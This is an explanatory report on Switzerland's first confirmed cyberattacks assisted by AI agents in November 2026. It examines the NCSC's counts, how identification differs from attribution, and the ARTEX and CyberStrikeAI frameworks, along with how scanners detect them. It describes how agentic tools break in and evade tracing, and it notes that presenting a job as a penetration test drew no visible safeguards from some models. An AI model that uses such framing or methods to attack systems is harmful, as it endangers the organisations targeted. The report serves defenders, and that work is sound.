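# How Switzerland identified AI agents behind cyberattacks in November 2026

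## What Switzerland announced in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the federal authority for cybersecurity, announced the country's first confirmed cyberattacks in which the attackers had used AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, runs them through software tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. The NCSC's German name is Bundesamt für Cybersicherheit (BACS), and French-language media call it the OFCS. It is separate from the British agency with the same English name.

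The NCSC's announcement, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, is a single web page, half of it advice. The agency wrote that it had received the reports "in recent days". The attacks had hit companies and operators of critical infrastructure (organisations whose services the country depends on, such as power, water, telecoms and public authorities) in at least two sectors. In every attack the agency knew of, the intruders had got into the victim's systems. It called this a shift in the threat and said it expected more attacks that were fast and successful.

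The agency named no victims in its announcement and wrote nothing about who the attackers were. It also didn't give the number of cases. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, put the number at five, and it has risen since. The agency gave no dates for the attacks. "In recent days" refers to when the reports arrived, and a break-in can happen well before anyone reports it.

The agency also did not explain how it, or anyone else, had established that an AI agent was involved in any of these cases. It described how such tools generally behave, named two examples, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, and said that it shares technical indicators for detecting them with operators of critical infrastructure. This implies that the NCSC has some means of recognising the tools, but does not show that it used those means in these cases. Its own analysts may have examined the logs, or a victim's security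 team may have reached the conclusion first and passed it on.

The agency's confidentiality policy partly explains its silence. La Télé's *Cyberattaques liées à l’IA en Suisse* (2026), a news agency story from 6 December, when the tally stood at twelve reports, includes the NCSC's description of the policy. The agency treats reports as confidential, does not comment on single incidents, and publishes information about an incident only if doing so improves protection or the people concerned agree. This explains the missing names, but it explains the missing method less well, since the agency could describe a type of evidence without naming anyone. Perhaps it did not want to teach attackers which traces to hide, but it did not give that reason in the notice.

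### How an AI agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A programmer turns it into an agent by connecting it to a second program, which gives the model a goal and a list of tools it may use. When the model writes a command, the second program runs it and adds the output to the model's input. The model then writes the next command, and this continues until the model writes that the task is finished or a person stops it.

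Suppose one photograph has stopped appearing on a hiking club's website, and the volunteer who looks after the site asks an agent to find out why and fix it.

1. The agent chooses to look at the page's code, runs the command, and finds that the page asks for a file with the name "summit.jpg".
2. It decides to list the contents of the picture folder. There is no "summit.jpg" there, but there is a "Summit.JPG".
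3. Many web servers treat capital and small letters as different, so the agent now has a likely cause. It renames the file.
4. It loads the page again to check. The photograph appears, and the agent stops.

Nobody told the agent to look for capital letters. If the folder had been empty, the agent would have done something else next, perhaps searched the backups.

Conventional automation means scanners and scripts that follow fixed rules, with no language model choosing the steps. A script for the same website could go through every page and list the missing pictures, faster and more cheaply than an agent. It could also correct capital letters if its author had thought of that, but it cannot deal with a cause its author did not foresee. A script's author chooses the steps beforehand, whereas an agent's model chooses each next step during the run, based on the latest result. *A cybersecurity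 AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) makes much the same distinction between automation and autonomy, based on adaptive behaviour, independent problem-solving and the amount of human intervention.

The cycle works the same way when the goal is a break-in. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on agents in cybersecurity, an attacking agent plans and uses tools over many steps and revises its actions as results come in, whereas older attack procedures were static enough to write down as a script. The NCSC calls such software an "agentic offensive framework". The agency describes a framework that independently searches for vulnerabilities, picks suitable attack tools, evaluates their results, then plans and carries out the next steps. Security specialists use the same software for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with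 its owner's permission to find vulnerabilities.

The weaknesses on the agency's list are old. Agents try standard or easily guessed passwords and exploit known flaws in software or in systems connected to the internet, as conventional scanners have done for years. The agency presents agents as different because they are fast, often taking a fraction of the time a human would need, and can switch to another known method when a defence blocks them. The overlap in methods makes the missing explanation matter more. If an intruder logs in with a guessed password, investigators need evidence beyond the login itself to tell whether a person, a script or an agent guessed it.

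The agency's general description concerns "such AI agents" at large, not the Swiss incidents in particular, and its list of weaknesses includes the words "for example." The agency's only statements about the method in the Swiss incidents were that the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks and that the use of agents led to the break-ins. "Led to" is a strong phrase, because the agency did not compare the agents with ordinary tools. An ordinary scanner might also have got in if a victim had left a default password on a system facing the internet.

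### Identification and attribution

A technical indicator is a trace that defenders can search for in logs or network traffic, such as an address, a software signature or a pattern of requests. Security engineers usually call these indicators of compromise. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine, 2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, explains that defenders rely on them to identify, trace and block malicious activity in networks and on individual devices. Operators of critical infrastructure who receive indicators from the NCSC can check their own records for them, but the public cannot because the agency did not include any in the notice.

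Identification means establishing that an attacker used an AI agent, while attribution means establishing who the attacker was. An investigator can succeed at one and fail at the other. A log may contain a clear signature of a particular attack tool, but if anyone can download that tool, the signature is little help in working out who ran it. Police may also arrest a hacker and never learn how much of the work a language model did.

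Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reported that the agency regarded its five cases as confirmed, although it was still unclear who was behind them. "Confirmed" here refers to the use of AI agents and does not mean that the authorities had attributed the attacks to anyone.

### The agency's wording and the headlines

The NCSC wrote that the attacks took place "with the assistance of an AI agent" and later that "the attackers" used the frameworks. In the agency's account, then, the attackers used the agent as a tool.

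Several Swiss outlets reversed this and described the agents as the attackers. The headline of Blick's *Des agents IA attaquent pour la première fois des réseaux clés* (2026), a wire story from the news agency ATS, says that AI agents attacked key networks, but the text says that unidentified attackers used AI programs. The story also dates the notice to Thursday 26 November, two days too late. Kleinschmidt (2026), in *«Wendepunkt»: Erstmals greifen KI-Agenten kritische Infrastrukturen in der Schweiz an*, for the news site Watson, also wrote that the agents attacked critical infrastructure, and called it a turning point. Swiss IT Magazine's *BACS bestätigt erfolgreiche Hackerangriffe von KI-Agenten* reported successful hacking attacks "by" AI agents. Others stayed closer to the source. Netzwoche's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten erreichen die Schweiz* (2026) described attacks "with" agents,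 and Abdullahi (2026) called the attacks "AI-assisted" in the title of *Switzerland Confirms First AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*.

"AI agents attack" suggests that the software picked its own victims or had no operator, and nothing in the notice supports either. But "assistance" may understate the agents' role, since the same notice describes them searching independently and then planning and executing the next steps, which is most of the job. Both descriptions would fit if people chose the targets and started the software, which then did the rest. That is a reasonable guess, but the agency did not describe how the work was divided.

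Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) kept the agency's phrase in its text, but its headline about a 100 per cent success rate was misleading. The headline was a fair reading of the notice that day, since every attack known to the agency had worked. The rate is close to worthless as a measure of how well AI agents break into Swiss systems, because it leaves out attempts that nobody noticed or reported. A day after the article, Schütz's figures already included one failed attack.

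The German version of the notice, BACS's *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten*, agrees with the English on the main point. It uses the phrase "mit Unterstützung eines KI-Agenten", which means "with the support of an AI agent", so the word "assistance" in the English version is not an artifact of translation. The two versions differ in two smaller ways.

- The English sentence "the NCSC has confirmed cases" is ambiguous. It can mean that the agency did the confirming, or that it has cases which somebody confirmed. The German "verfügt erstmals über bestätigte Fälle" allows only the second reading: the agency now has confirmed cases at its disposal. Who confirmed them, and by what test, the German leaves open.
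- Where the English summary speaks of attacks on "organisations" in Switzerland, the German has "Unternehmen", which means companies. A school or a public office is an organisation but not normally an Unternehmen, so the English wording casts the net a little wider. Both versions list operators of critical infrastructure separately.

### Degrees of autonomy

"Used an AI agent" covers a wide range of arrangements. At the low end, a person asks a model to explain an error message or write a few lines of code, then types every command personally. Strictly speaking, the model isn't an agent in this case, because it runs nothing. With more autonomy, the model proposes commands and software runs each one once the person approves it. With still more, the person sets a goal and checks on the agent occasionally. At the high end, the agent works almost alone, and the person may give only a single instruction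 at the start.

Researchers have divided this range into numbered levels. One scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, starts with AI as a tool, where a human fully controls the task and hands over only routine parts, and ends at level 5 with AI as an agent, meaning fully autonomous AI. The compendium cautions that most systems people call agents are not fully autonomous, so the NCSC's use of the word does not establish that the Swiss attacks were at level 5. The compendium also separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user, from capability, which is how well it performs. A successful break-in is evidence of capability but not of how often a person intervened, and breaking in through a default password requires little capability.

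The notice does not specify where the cases fall on this range. The term "agentic offensive framework" probably rules out the low end, because someone who only asks a chatbot for advice is not using a framework in the NCSC's sense. The cases could fall anywhere above that, and they may differ from one another.

Research systems of this type tend to be highly autonomous. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive systems with 35 defensive ones. The offensive systems clustered at level 3 of the survey's own scale and mostly ran without human approval, while most of the defensive ones fell between levels 0 and 2, usually with a person checking their actions. This makes it plausible that the attackers in the Swiss case let their software run with little supervision, but it is not evidence that they did. The survey covers systems built by October 2025, and a person running a tool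 that can work alone can still watch every step.

### What the agency advised

The NCSC asked companies to install critical security updates on systems reachable from the internet as soon as possible, and no later than 24 hours after release. It also asked them to expose fewer systems to the internet, require multi-factor authentication or passkeys for every internal service reachable from outside, and keep access rights to a minimum. It advised them to watch for unusual behaviour in accounts and systems, and to test their defences regularly. The German text is slightly looser. It gives the 24-hour limit without specifying when the period begins, and it uses "zeitnah" (promptly) for how soon the measures should be in place, where the English text uses "without delay". None of this advice is specific to AI, which fits the agency's view that the agents use familiar methods but work faster.

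## Why the agency called these the first confirmed cases, and how the count changed

The NCSC's figures on AI agents are counts of the reports it received. Reporting is mandatory for some victims and voluntary for others. Since 1 April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report certain cyberattacks to the agency within 24 hours. *Cross-border cyberthreats require international solutions* lists energy and drinking water suppliers, transport companies, and cantonal and local administrations among those covered (the cantons are the 26 member states of the Swiss federation). Operators that failed to report faced no sanctions until 1 October 2025.

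The duty to report is part of the Information Security Act, a federal law whose list of critical operators also includes universities, banks and postal services. Operators must report only some attacks, such as those that endanger the operation of critical infrastructure, leak or alter data, or come with blackmail or threats. An operator would not normally have to report a password-guessing program that its firewall blocked, though it could choose to.

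Anyone else can report voluntarily, and nearly all reports come in that way. The NCSC's *Semi-Annual Report 2024/II* (2025) records 62,954 reports in 2024, before the duty existed. Its *Semi-Annual Report 2025/I* (2025) records 35,727 in the first half of 2025, 58 per cent of them about fraud. For the second half of 2025, Penta's *AI-powered cyberattacks*, a consultancy's summary of the agency's findings, gives about 29,000 voluntary reports and 145 mandatory ones. Constantin reported that some of the first victims of AI agents were small and medium-sized companies that came forward voluntarily.

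The date the agency received a report is a poor guide to when anyone identified an AI agent. Suppose a technician at a waterworks notices on Monday morning that an administrator's account logged in at 3 a.m. and copied a customer database. Because data has leaked, the waterworks has until Tuesday morning to report, and by then it may know little more than that somebody got in. It can add details later, and these will probably include the evidence on whether a person, a script or an agent carried out the attack, because someone has to go through the logs first.

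The agency's confidentiality policy leaves victims to decide whether to speak publicly, and a spokeswoman would not tell the newswire Keystone-SDA which cantonal authority the attackers had breached. The University of Lugano announced its own breach, according to Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026). For the other cases, the public has only totals and types of victim, so nobody outside the agency can follow an individual case from one count to the next.

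### Who concluded that an AI agent was involved

Public sources don't show whether the victims, their security firms or the agency's analysts first concluded that an AI agent was involved in the cases the agency counted. The agency wrote only that it had received reports of attacks in which an AI agent assisted. That wording could cover a victim who suspected an agent when reporting the attack, or one who reported an ordinary break-in and whose logs later showed the agency's analysts traces of an agent.

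The University of Lugano comes closest to an answer. Its operational director pointed to system logs as a sign of an automated attack, but Netzwoche does not say whether the university had formed this view before it contacted the agency.

How reliable the totals are depends on whether the agency examined every case itself or accepted the victims' own conclusions. A single team would have applied a single standard, but if the victims judged their own cases, the December total of twelve could reflect twelve different standards, some of them low. For example, an IT department that sees hundreds of requests a minute may mistake a conventional scanner for an AI agent.

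Searching old logs for the indicators that the agency shares with critical operators is a sensible way to find more cases. But if an indicator wrongly matched some conventional tool, every operator that used it would make the same mistake, and their reports would seem to support one another. It is not known whether any of the later reports arose this way.

### What "first" means

The German notice is more precise on this point. BACS wrote that such attacks had been "erstmals … gemeldet" (reported to it for the first time). Like the phrase about confirmed cases, this describes what the agency knew and does not rule out earlier attacks in Switzerland that nobody reported, or that victims reported without anyone noticing the agent.

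BACS made a stronger claim about SMS blasters, devices that send text messages directly to nearby phones, bypassing the phone companies' filters. In its half-yearly report on the second half of 2025, it wrote that criminals had used them in Switzerland for the first time from summer 2025. Its statement about AI agents covers only when the reports began, not when criminals started using agents. The difference in wording may be unintentional, but it is justified, because an agent's login may look like any other, while an SMS blaster leaves strange messages on many people's phones.

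Earlier cases may have gone uncounted. Most companies have never had a duty to report attacks. Even critical operators had none before April 2025 and faced no sanctions until October 2025. Victims who did report may not have looked for an agent, since until recently few had any reason to. The tools were also available before the first reports arrived. The agency wrote that the number of agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October 2026, so about half as many were already online then. None of this shows that an earlier attack by an agent took place. The agency could check old cases against its current indicators, but it has not announced such a search.

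"First" also applies only to agents, because the agency had already written about criminals' use of AI. According to Penta, the agency's report on the second half of 2025 described attackers who used generative AI to personalise campaigns on a large scale. For example, a criminal can have a model write a thousand emails that each mention the recipient's employer. But a person still has to open the email and fall for it, and the model runs nothing on the victim's systems.

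Much of the rest of that report also covered ways of deceiving people, including fake search engine advertisements, fraudulent phone calls, and double phishing, in which criminals phone people who have just fallen for a phishing message and cheat them again. BACS also counted 57 voluntary reports of ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. The NCSC's *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026), the accompanying press release, described attacks as becoming more targeted and complex.

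That report covers a period that ended almost eleven months before the November notice, so it is an old baseline. A report on the first half of 2026 would fill only part of the gap, since it would end several months before the increase in tools that the agency described.

### The counts

Schütz, the agency's director, gave the first figures to the public broadcaster SRF on 26 November, and SRF published new ones on 2 December. The newspaper NZZ am Sonntag then first reported a higher count, which the agency confirmed to the news agency Keystone-SDA. La Télé carried Keystone-SDA's story on 6 December, and Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) gave the same figures on 7 December.

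| Date in 2026 | What the agency counted | Total | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Attacks known to it | Not given | All | NCSC |
| 26 November | Confirmed cases | 5, of which 3 against critical infrastructure | 4, of which 2 against critical infrastructure | Constantin |
| 2 December | Institutions, in four sectors | 10 | 3 | Netzwoche |
| 6 and 7 December | Reports concerning critical infrastructure | 12, of which 11 described | 4 of the 11, including one by paid researchers | La Télé, Inside IT |

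The totals are hard to compare because the second column changes from row to row, and attacks, cases, institutions and reports are different things. If intruders break into an IT provider and reach a customer's data, the provider and the customer may each report the same attack. One institution can also suffer several attacks.

The word "confirmed" became less prominent as well. Blick quoted Schütz as saying "five confirmed cases", and the web address of SRF's story that day contains the same phrase in German. The address of SRF's December story instead contains the German for "ten reported cases". A journalist or web editor probably chose that wording, so it is weak evidence of a change at the agency. Netzwoche wrote that the agency had confirmed the attacks on all ten institutions, but the December totals may include reports that the agency had not examined as closely as the first five.

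Some of the press also misreported the one trend the agency had described, which was growth since October in the number of freely available AI agents. La Télé and Inside IT both covered it under a subheading about a doubling in the number of attacks, although the text below was about the agents. A photo caption in Blick dated the five cases "since October", but Schütz had told SRF that all five reports had arrived in recent days.

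The number of reports more than doubled in ten days, from five to twelve. That is fast compared with mandatory reporting, which produced 145 reports in the second half of 2025, or between five and six a week, for cyberattacks of every kind. At that rate, two weeks would bring about eleven reports, compared with the twelve about AI agents alone. The comparison is rough because some of the twelve may have been voluntary.

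Either more attacks or more attention could explain the rise. Every operator in the country had learned what to look for from the notice of 24 November, which gave IT departments a reason to recheck unusual failed logins they had earlier set aside.

### Why the number of successes fell

The first discrepancy is that Schütz's figures included a failed attack, although the agency's notice two days earlier had described every known attack as successful. Constantin noticed the mismatch and added that SRF's report did not explain it. Both statements could have been correct when they were made, since the notice gave no total and a report of a failed attack could have arrived on the Tuesday evening or the Wednesday. The agency may also have already known about the failed attack and worded its notice loosely.

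The drop from four successes to three is harder to explain, because a break-in that had succeeded should still have counted a week later. The most likely explanation is that the two totals covered different groups of victims. Three of Schütz's five cases were attacks on critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded. The remaining two cases must have been attacks on ordinary companies, and both must have succeeded for the total to reach four.

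The ten cases of 2 December appear to exclude those companies. Netzwoche listed six attacks on cantonal authorities, one of them successful, one successful attack each on an IT service provider and an educational institution, and two failed attacks on financial companies. These account for all ten attacks, including the three successes, and all four sectors. A few days later the same ten appeared in a list that Inside IT explicitly described as attacks on critical infrastructure.

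If this is right, the number of successful attacks on critical infrastructure rose from two to three, while the published total fell from four to three. The agency has not confirmed this. It may instead have reviewed one of the November cases and decided that no agent was involved, or it may have counted the IT provider as an ordinary company in November and later moved it to the critical group.

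If the first explanation is right, the agency would have known of at least fourteen cases in early December, because the two companies would be added to the twelve reports. Only one of the seven reports about critical infrastructure that arrived between 26 November and 2 December would concern a successful attack. The agency heard almost entirely about break-ins before the notice and mostly about failed attempts afterwards. This would be expected if the notice, or the indicators, had led operators to report attempts they would earlier have ignored.

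### The postal case and the missing report

The December figures include a successful attack in the postal sector that was not a crime. It was part of a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays security researchers to find and report weaknesses in its systems. According to Inside IT, the researchers were paid for their result. The news agency did not name the organisation or the researchers in its story.

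The case fits the definition of a successful attack, which requires only that the intruder gets in. It also shows that the tools can work against a real Swiss organisation. But it is not evidence of a threat from criminals, and a reader who saw only the total of twelve would not know it was included. It is unclear why the agency counted it. The organisation may have reported the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, or the agency may count any use of an agent against critical infrastructure, whatever the purpose.

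The postal case may also be the one in which identification was easiest. Researchers who want their reward normally have to explain how they got in, so the organisation could have asked them which software they used, which it could not expect criminals to reveal. Even if the agency is quite certain about the postal case, that certainty does not extend to the other eleven.

With the postal case, the news agency's story describes eleven attacks: six on cantonal authorities, two on financial companies, and one each on an IT provider, an educational institution and an organisation in the postal sector. The story doesn't describe the twelfth reported attack. The agency may have withheld the details because they would have identified the victim, or the journalists may have left it out by mistake. Since its outcome is unknown, four or five of the twelve attacks could have succeeded, or three or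 four if the paid researchers are excluded.

### What the success rate is worth

The success rate of AI agents in the reported cases fell from 100 per cent on 24 November to 80 per cent on 26 November and 30 per cent on 2 December. The rate fell because the set of reports changed, as it is implausible that the software got so much worse in eight days.

One problem is that ten cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three of the ten cases of 2 December were successful attacks. Even if the ten were a random sample of all attacks with AI agents in Switzerland, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7 to 65 per cent.

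They are not a random sample, however, and this does more damage. Each case is in the count because somebody noticed an attack, suspected or found an AI agent, and reported it. Call the true share of successful attacks *s*. Let *a* be the chance that a successful attack ends up in a report, and *b* the same chance for a failed one. The share of successes among the reports is then

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

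This equals *s* only if *a* and *b* are the same, which is rare. Victims that have lost data have a strong reason, and often a duty, to report the attack, while those whose defences held may never learn about it.

The effect can be large. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a true success rate of 2 per cent. Victims report 5 of the 20 successful attacks but only 2 of the 980 failed ones, so 71 per cent of the reports the agency receives are of successes. If the agency then publishes a warning and operators search their logs, the number of reported failures might rise from 2 to 20. The success rate among the reports would drop to 20 per cent, although the attacks were the same. The Swiss figures moved in the same direction after 24 November.

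The count can also be biased in the other direction, because a careful intruder may get in unnoticed and never be counted. According to the NCSC's *Current figures*, the agency's general statistics include incidents that the person reporting them detected early enough to prevent any damage. The number of failed attempts the agency hears about therefore depends heavily on who is watching their systems and whether they think a failed attempt is worth reporting.

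The cases may also not be independent. Five of the six attacks on cantonal authorities failed, which would be modest evidence of good defences if six different groups were responsible. But one person could have used the same tool against all six authorities, and the five failures would then count more like one failure than five. The agency has not published anything that shows which happened.

"Successful" also doesn't indicate how much harm an attack did. The term covers both an intruder who looked around a forgotten test server and one who copied a whole database. Schütz told SRF on 26 November that there had been no major outages, although four of the five attacks known at that point had succeeded. On 2 December, with ten institutions on the list, he said he did not expect an "apocalypse" of attacks but that they were becoming faster and more intense, according to Netzwoche.

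## The attack tools the agency named, and how they can be recognised

The NCSC mentioned ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI in a passage about the growing number of AI agents reachable over the internet. It did not say which tools the attackers used in any of the Swiss break-ins, so they may have used neither. Other tools were available to them. *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), from the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, lists 15 frameworks that the foundation looks for in daily scans of the internet. Some of them are modified copies of ARTEX.

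### ARTEX

According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning from 13 November, a developer with the username "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on the code-sharing website GitHub in July 2026. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August and names the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said ARTEX was for authorised security testing, limited to systems that the client had agreed to let the tester attack. Attackers were using it by August. On 8 October the developer published a statement denying responsibility for other people's crimes and removed the program from GitHub.

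ARTEX has no built-in language model. Its user connects it to a model from an outside company, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or DeepSeek, and sets a goal in ordinary language. Several specialised agents then turn the goal into commands and run them, while the user can follow the work on a control page, or console. The FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on copies that attackers controlled. DeepSeek's Flash models were used most because they were capable and fairly cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when the user presented the job as a penetration test.

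The model runs in its provider's data centre and ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, so there is no copy of ARTEX on the victim's machine, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Investigators who search a hacked computer for ARTEX, as they would for a virus, won't find it, though the attacker may have left other software behind.

Removing the original did little to stop ARTEX from spreading. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November it had more than 6,900 forks, which are copies that other programmers can change. There is also a commercial version.

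### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI is older. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, an analysis by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, dates the tool's first code on GitHub to 8 November 2025. Its developer, who uses the name "Ed1s0nZ", described it as a security testing platform. It combines more than 100 security tools with an "orchestration engine" that coordinates them. Users can choose predefined roles and skills for different kinds of test, and a dashboard shows the state of the work.

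A later description of CyberStrikeAI, in The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026), adds human oversight, evidence and replay. Replay requires a stored record of each run, which can also serve as the agent's memory. The human oversight is presumably optional, so proof that an attacker used CyberStrikeAI would not show how autonomously the tool had worked.

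ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, bought CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026. By 30 November it had withdrawn the open-source version because attackers were abusing the tool. The GitHub page had carried a warning to test only systems that the user owned or had permission to test. The project had more than 1,300 forks before its removal, and some are still online.

Team Cymru believes that Ed1s0nZ has some ties to the Chinese government. Its evidence is indirect. The developer shared the tool with a project run by Knownsec, a company that reportedly works for Chinese intelligence and the military. The developer also displayed, and later deleted, an award from a vulnerability database that China's Ministry of State Security oversees. Even if Team Cymru is right, the developer's ties are hardly any evidence of who attacked a Swiss company or canton.

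### How scanners find the servers

A user of one of these tools can install it on a rented server and open its console in a web browser. Unless they restrict access, anyone else who connects to that server can load the page too. Several organisations routinely connect to addresses all over the internet and store the replies, which they can then search for a feature that every copy of a tool shares. This may be the page's title, its favicon (the small picture in the browser tab), a banner (a short text that a program sends when another computer connects) or a certificate (the file a server uses to set up an encrypted connection).

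The security company Intezer counted ARTEX consoles by their favicon, The Hacker News reported. The icon is the same in every version, including the English translation and renamed forks, so searching for it finds forks such as ScopeWeaver that a search for the word "ARTEX" could miss. The method misses consoles whose operators have replaced the icon, which takes little skill. It also misses consoles behind a firewall, which is why the FBI thinks the true number of copies is probably much higher than the visible number.

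A match shows that the software was running at an address on a particular day, but investigators need a link to a victim to show that somebody used it in an attack.

### From a server to a victim

Team Cymru established such a link for one CyberStrikeAI server, starting from an address that Amazon's security researchers had published in connection with attacks on FortiGate firewalls.

1. Team Cymru looked up the address in its scan records and found a banner with the word "CyberStrikeAI".
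2. It then searched its NetFlow data, which are records of which addresses exchanged traffic, and found connections between the server and FortiGate devices.
3. It looked for other servers running the software. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026 it saw 21 addresses, including the first.

The case is strongest for the first address, because Amazon had a separate reason to suspect it. For the other 20, Team Cymru published only the finding that CyberStrikeAI was running there, and no traffic to victims. Traffic records normally contain addresses, times and amounts of data but not the content, so they can show that a server contacted a firewall, but investigators need the victim's own logs to find out whether the attacker got in.

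Of the 21 addresses, 16 were in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Team Cymru's list places one, the address from Amazon's report, in Switzerland. That address has no known connection with the Swiss cases, which came to light ten months later. Attackers can rent servers in almost any country, so a server's location doesn't reliably show where its user or the victims are.

An attack can be hard to trace from the victim to the console for several reasons. One is that the attacker may use a relay, a computer that passes traffic on. The victim's logs then contain the relay's address, and a scan of the relay finds no console. An organisation with records of the relay's traffic might still trace the connection back, but a single victim normally has no such records. ReversingLabs, another security company, analysed 184 builds of ARTEX from 11 forks and found agents that replaced blocked addresses within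 minutes, according to The Hacker News.

Addresses also pass from one user to another. The median ARTEX console in Intezer's data stayed reachable for only 8 days. The FBI warned on 5 December, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that an address may pass from an attacker to a harmless service ("super intelligence" is the FBI's term for AI here). Suppose a hospital finds that an address on a list of ARTEX servers connected to its network in September. If the scanners saw the console there only in November, the connection may have come from an earlier user of the address who had no connection to ARTEX.

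Even when the dates match, the traffic may have come from something else on the same server. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported that researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. An attacker with such a server could break in by hand rather than use the agent.

Finally, the person behind the agent may be a legitimate tester. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026), by Joensen of the Danish company Baldur Security, describes how a test can reach the wrong company. A company hires someone to test every system under its internet domain, but an old entry in the domain's records still points to a server that now belongs to another company. ARTEX may then attack the second company, which never agreed to a test. That company would find real traces of an AI agent in its logs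 and could report an attack in good faith, although no criminal was involved. In Joensen's own trial, the software was quick to consider companies that resembled the target but were out of scope.

Decoys can help to distinguish attack tools in use from those that are only installed. Shadowserver operates honeypots, systems that exist only to attract attackers and that ordinary users have no reason to visit. Between 9 and 23 November, they received traffic from more than 80 addresses that were running attack frameworks. That is about 2 per cent of the number of servers Shadowserver could see on 23 November. The rest are not necessarily harmless, because an attacker interested in one particular bank has no reason to touch a decoy.

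### The claimed doubling

The NCSC said the number of AI agents accessible via the internet had "almost doubled" since October 2026, but it gave no absolute figures and did not explain what it had counted or how.

The sentence probably refers to running copies with reachable consoles, since scanning organisations count those and the agency took the increase as a sign that the tools were becoming more widespread. Taken literally, it could also refer to the number of different programs on offer, which could plausibly have risen from eight to fifteen. Shadowserver's scans are one possible source of the figures, but the foundation wrote on 25 November that it had begun them only recently, so it may have had no figure for October.

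Other counts make a near doubling plausible. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) gave the scanning company Censys's figure on 5 November, and *Inside ARTEX* (2026), from the security company Check Point, appeared the same day. The FBI took its figure of "over 1,600" consoles from security researchers, so it is not an additional count.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Date or period in 2026 | Number |
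|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | Servers with an exposed copy of ARTEX | Published 5 November | 1,465 |
| Check Point | Live, public copies of ARTEX | Published 5 November | 1,608 |
| Check Point | All systems that had hosted ARTEX | Published 5 November | 2,557 |
| Shadowserver Foundation | Exposed copies of 15 frameworks | 23 November | About 4,200 |
| The Hacker News | ARTEX consoles online during one week | Week to 24 November | About 4,200 |
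| The Hacker News | All addresses with an ARTEX console | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |

ARTEX made up around 70 per cent of Shadowserver's total on most days, or about 2,900 copies. That is nearly double the roughly 1,500 that Censys and Check Point saw in early November, less than three weeks before, although the counts used different methods. Shadowserver's scans also found around 500 copies of CyberStrikeAI. The two figures of about 4,200 match only by coincidence, since one covers 15 frameworks on a single day and the other covers ARTEX alone over a week.

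The result also depends heavily on the starting date, and "since October" could refer to early or late October. Intezer's data contain 831 addresses from before the developer removed ARTEX on 8 October, and the total grew tenfold from then to 24 November. If the new consoles appeared at a steady rate, there were already about 4,500 by the end of October, and the total slightly less than doubled after that.

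Daily figures are erratic too, so comparing only two dates can mislead. Shadowserver's total rose from just under 3,700 to about 4,200 between 22 and 23 November, largely because the number of copies of one framework, PentestCode, tripled. A similar surge in Cobalt Strike, an older penetration-testing program that criminals also use, was short-lived. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* records one visible server in a particular network on 1 December 2025, 407 on 15 December and none on 22 December.

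Even a real doubling of visible servers would not necessarily mean twice as many attacks. Many of the ARTEX consoles belong to researchers and to red teams, who attack an organisation's systems at its request. The number of these users probably grew as ARTEX became famous, because security teams wanted to try the tool they were being warned about. Intezer also counted addresses, so an operator who moves to a new server every week is counted as a new console each time.

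The server count can also understate the number of attacks. The FBI reported that small groups can use ARTEX to run several intrusion campaigns at once, so attacks could multiply while the number of servers stayed the same. Operators could also learn to hide their consoles, which would lower the count without any drop in attacks. The increase does show that more people are installing the tools, or installing them more often, and the NCSC had good reason to mention it, but it is a very rough measure of the danger to Swiss organisations.

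### Naming a tool and finding its traces

Microsoft has linked CyberStrikeAI to a specific break-in. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder reached subscriber records at an internet provider and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. The NCSC's notice contains no comparable account of a Swiss case. It names two tools that attackers could have used, but showing that they used either one would require traces from a victim's systems.

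The most direct trace would be the tool's name. In its December notice, the FBI wrote that the word "artex" may appear in file names or in the user agent, the text a program sends to a website to identify itself. A match would be useful evidence, but the FBI warned that attackers can change or fake this text. Someone could add "artex" to an ordinary script to mislead investigators. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reported a related warning from Amazon executives that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

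Several traces that agree would be much stronger evidence than a single one. For instance, a victim's log might contain the word "artex" in requests from an address where scanners had found an ARTEX console that same day, when nobody was running an authorised test. The NCSC may have evidence of this quality for some of its cases. Lists of addresses and file signatures are less reliable on their own because they go out of date quickly. The Hacker News recommends checking old logs against them but relying more on patterns of behaviour, which change less from one fork to the next.

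## The signs in an attack that point to an AI agent

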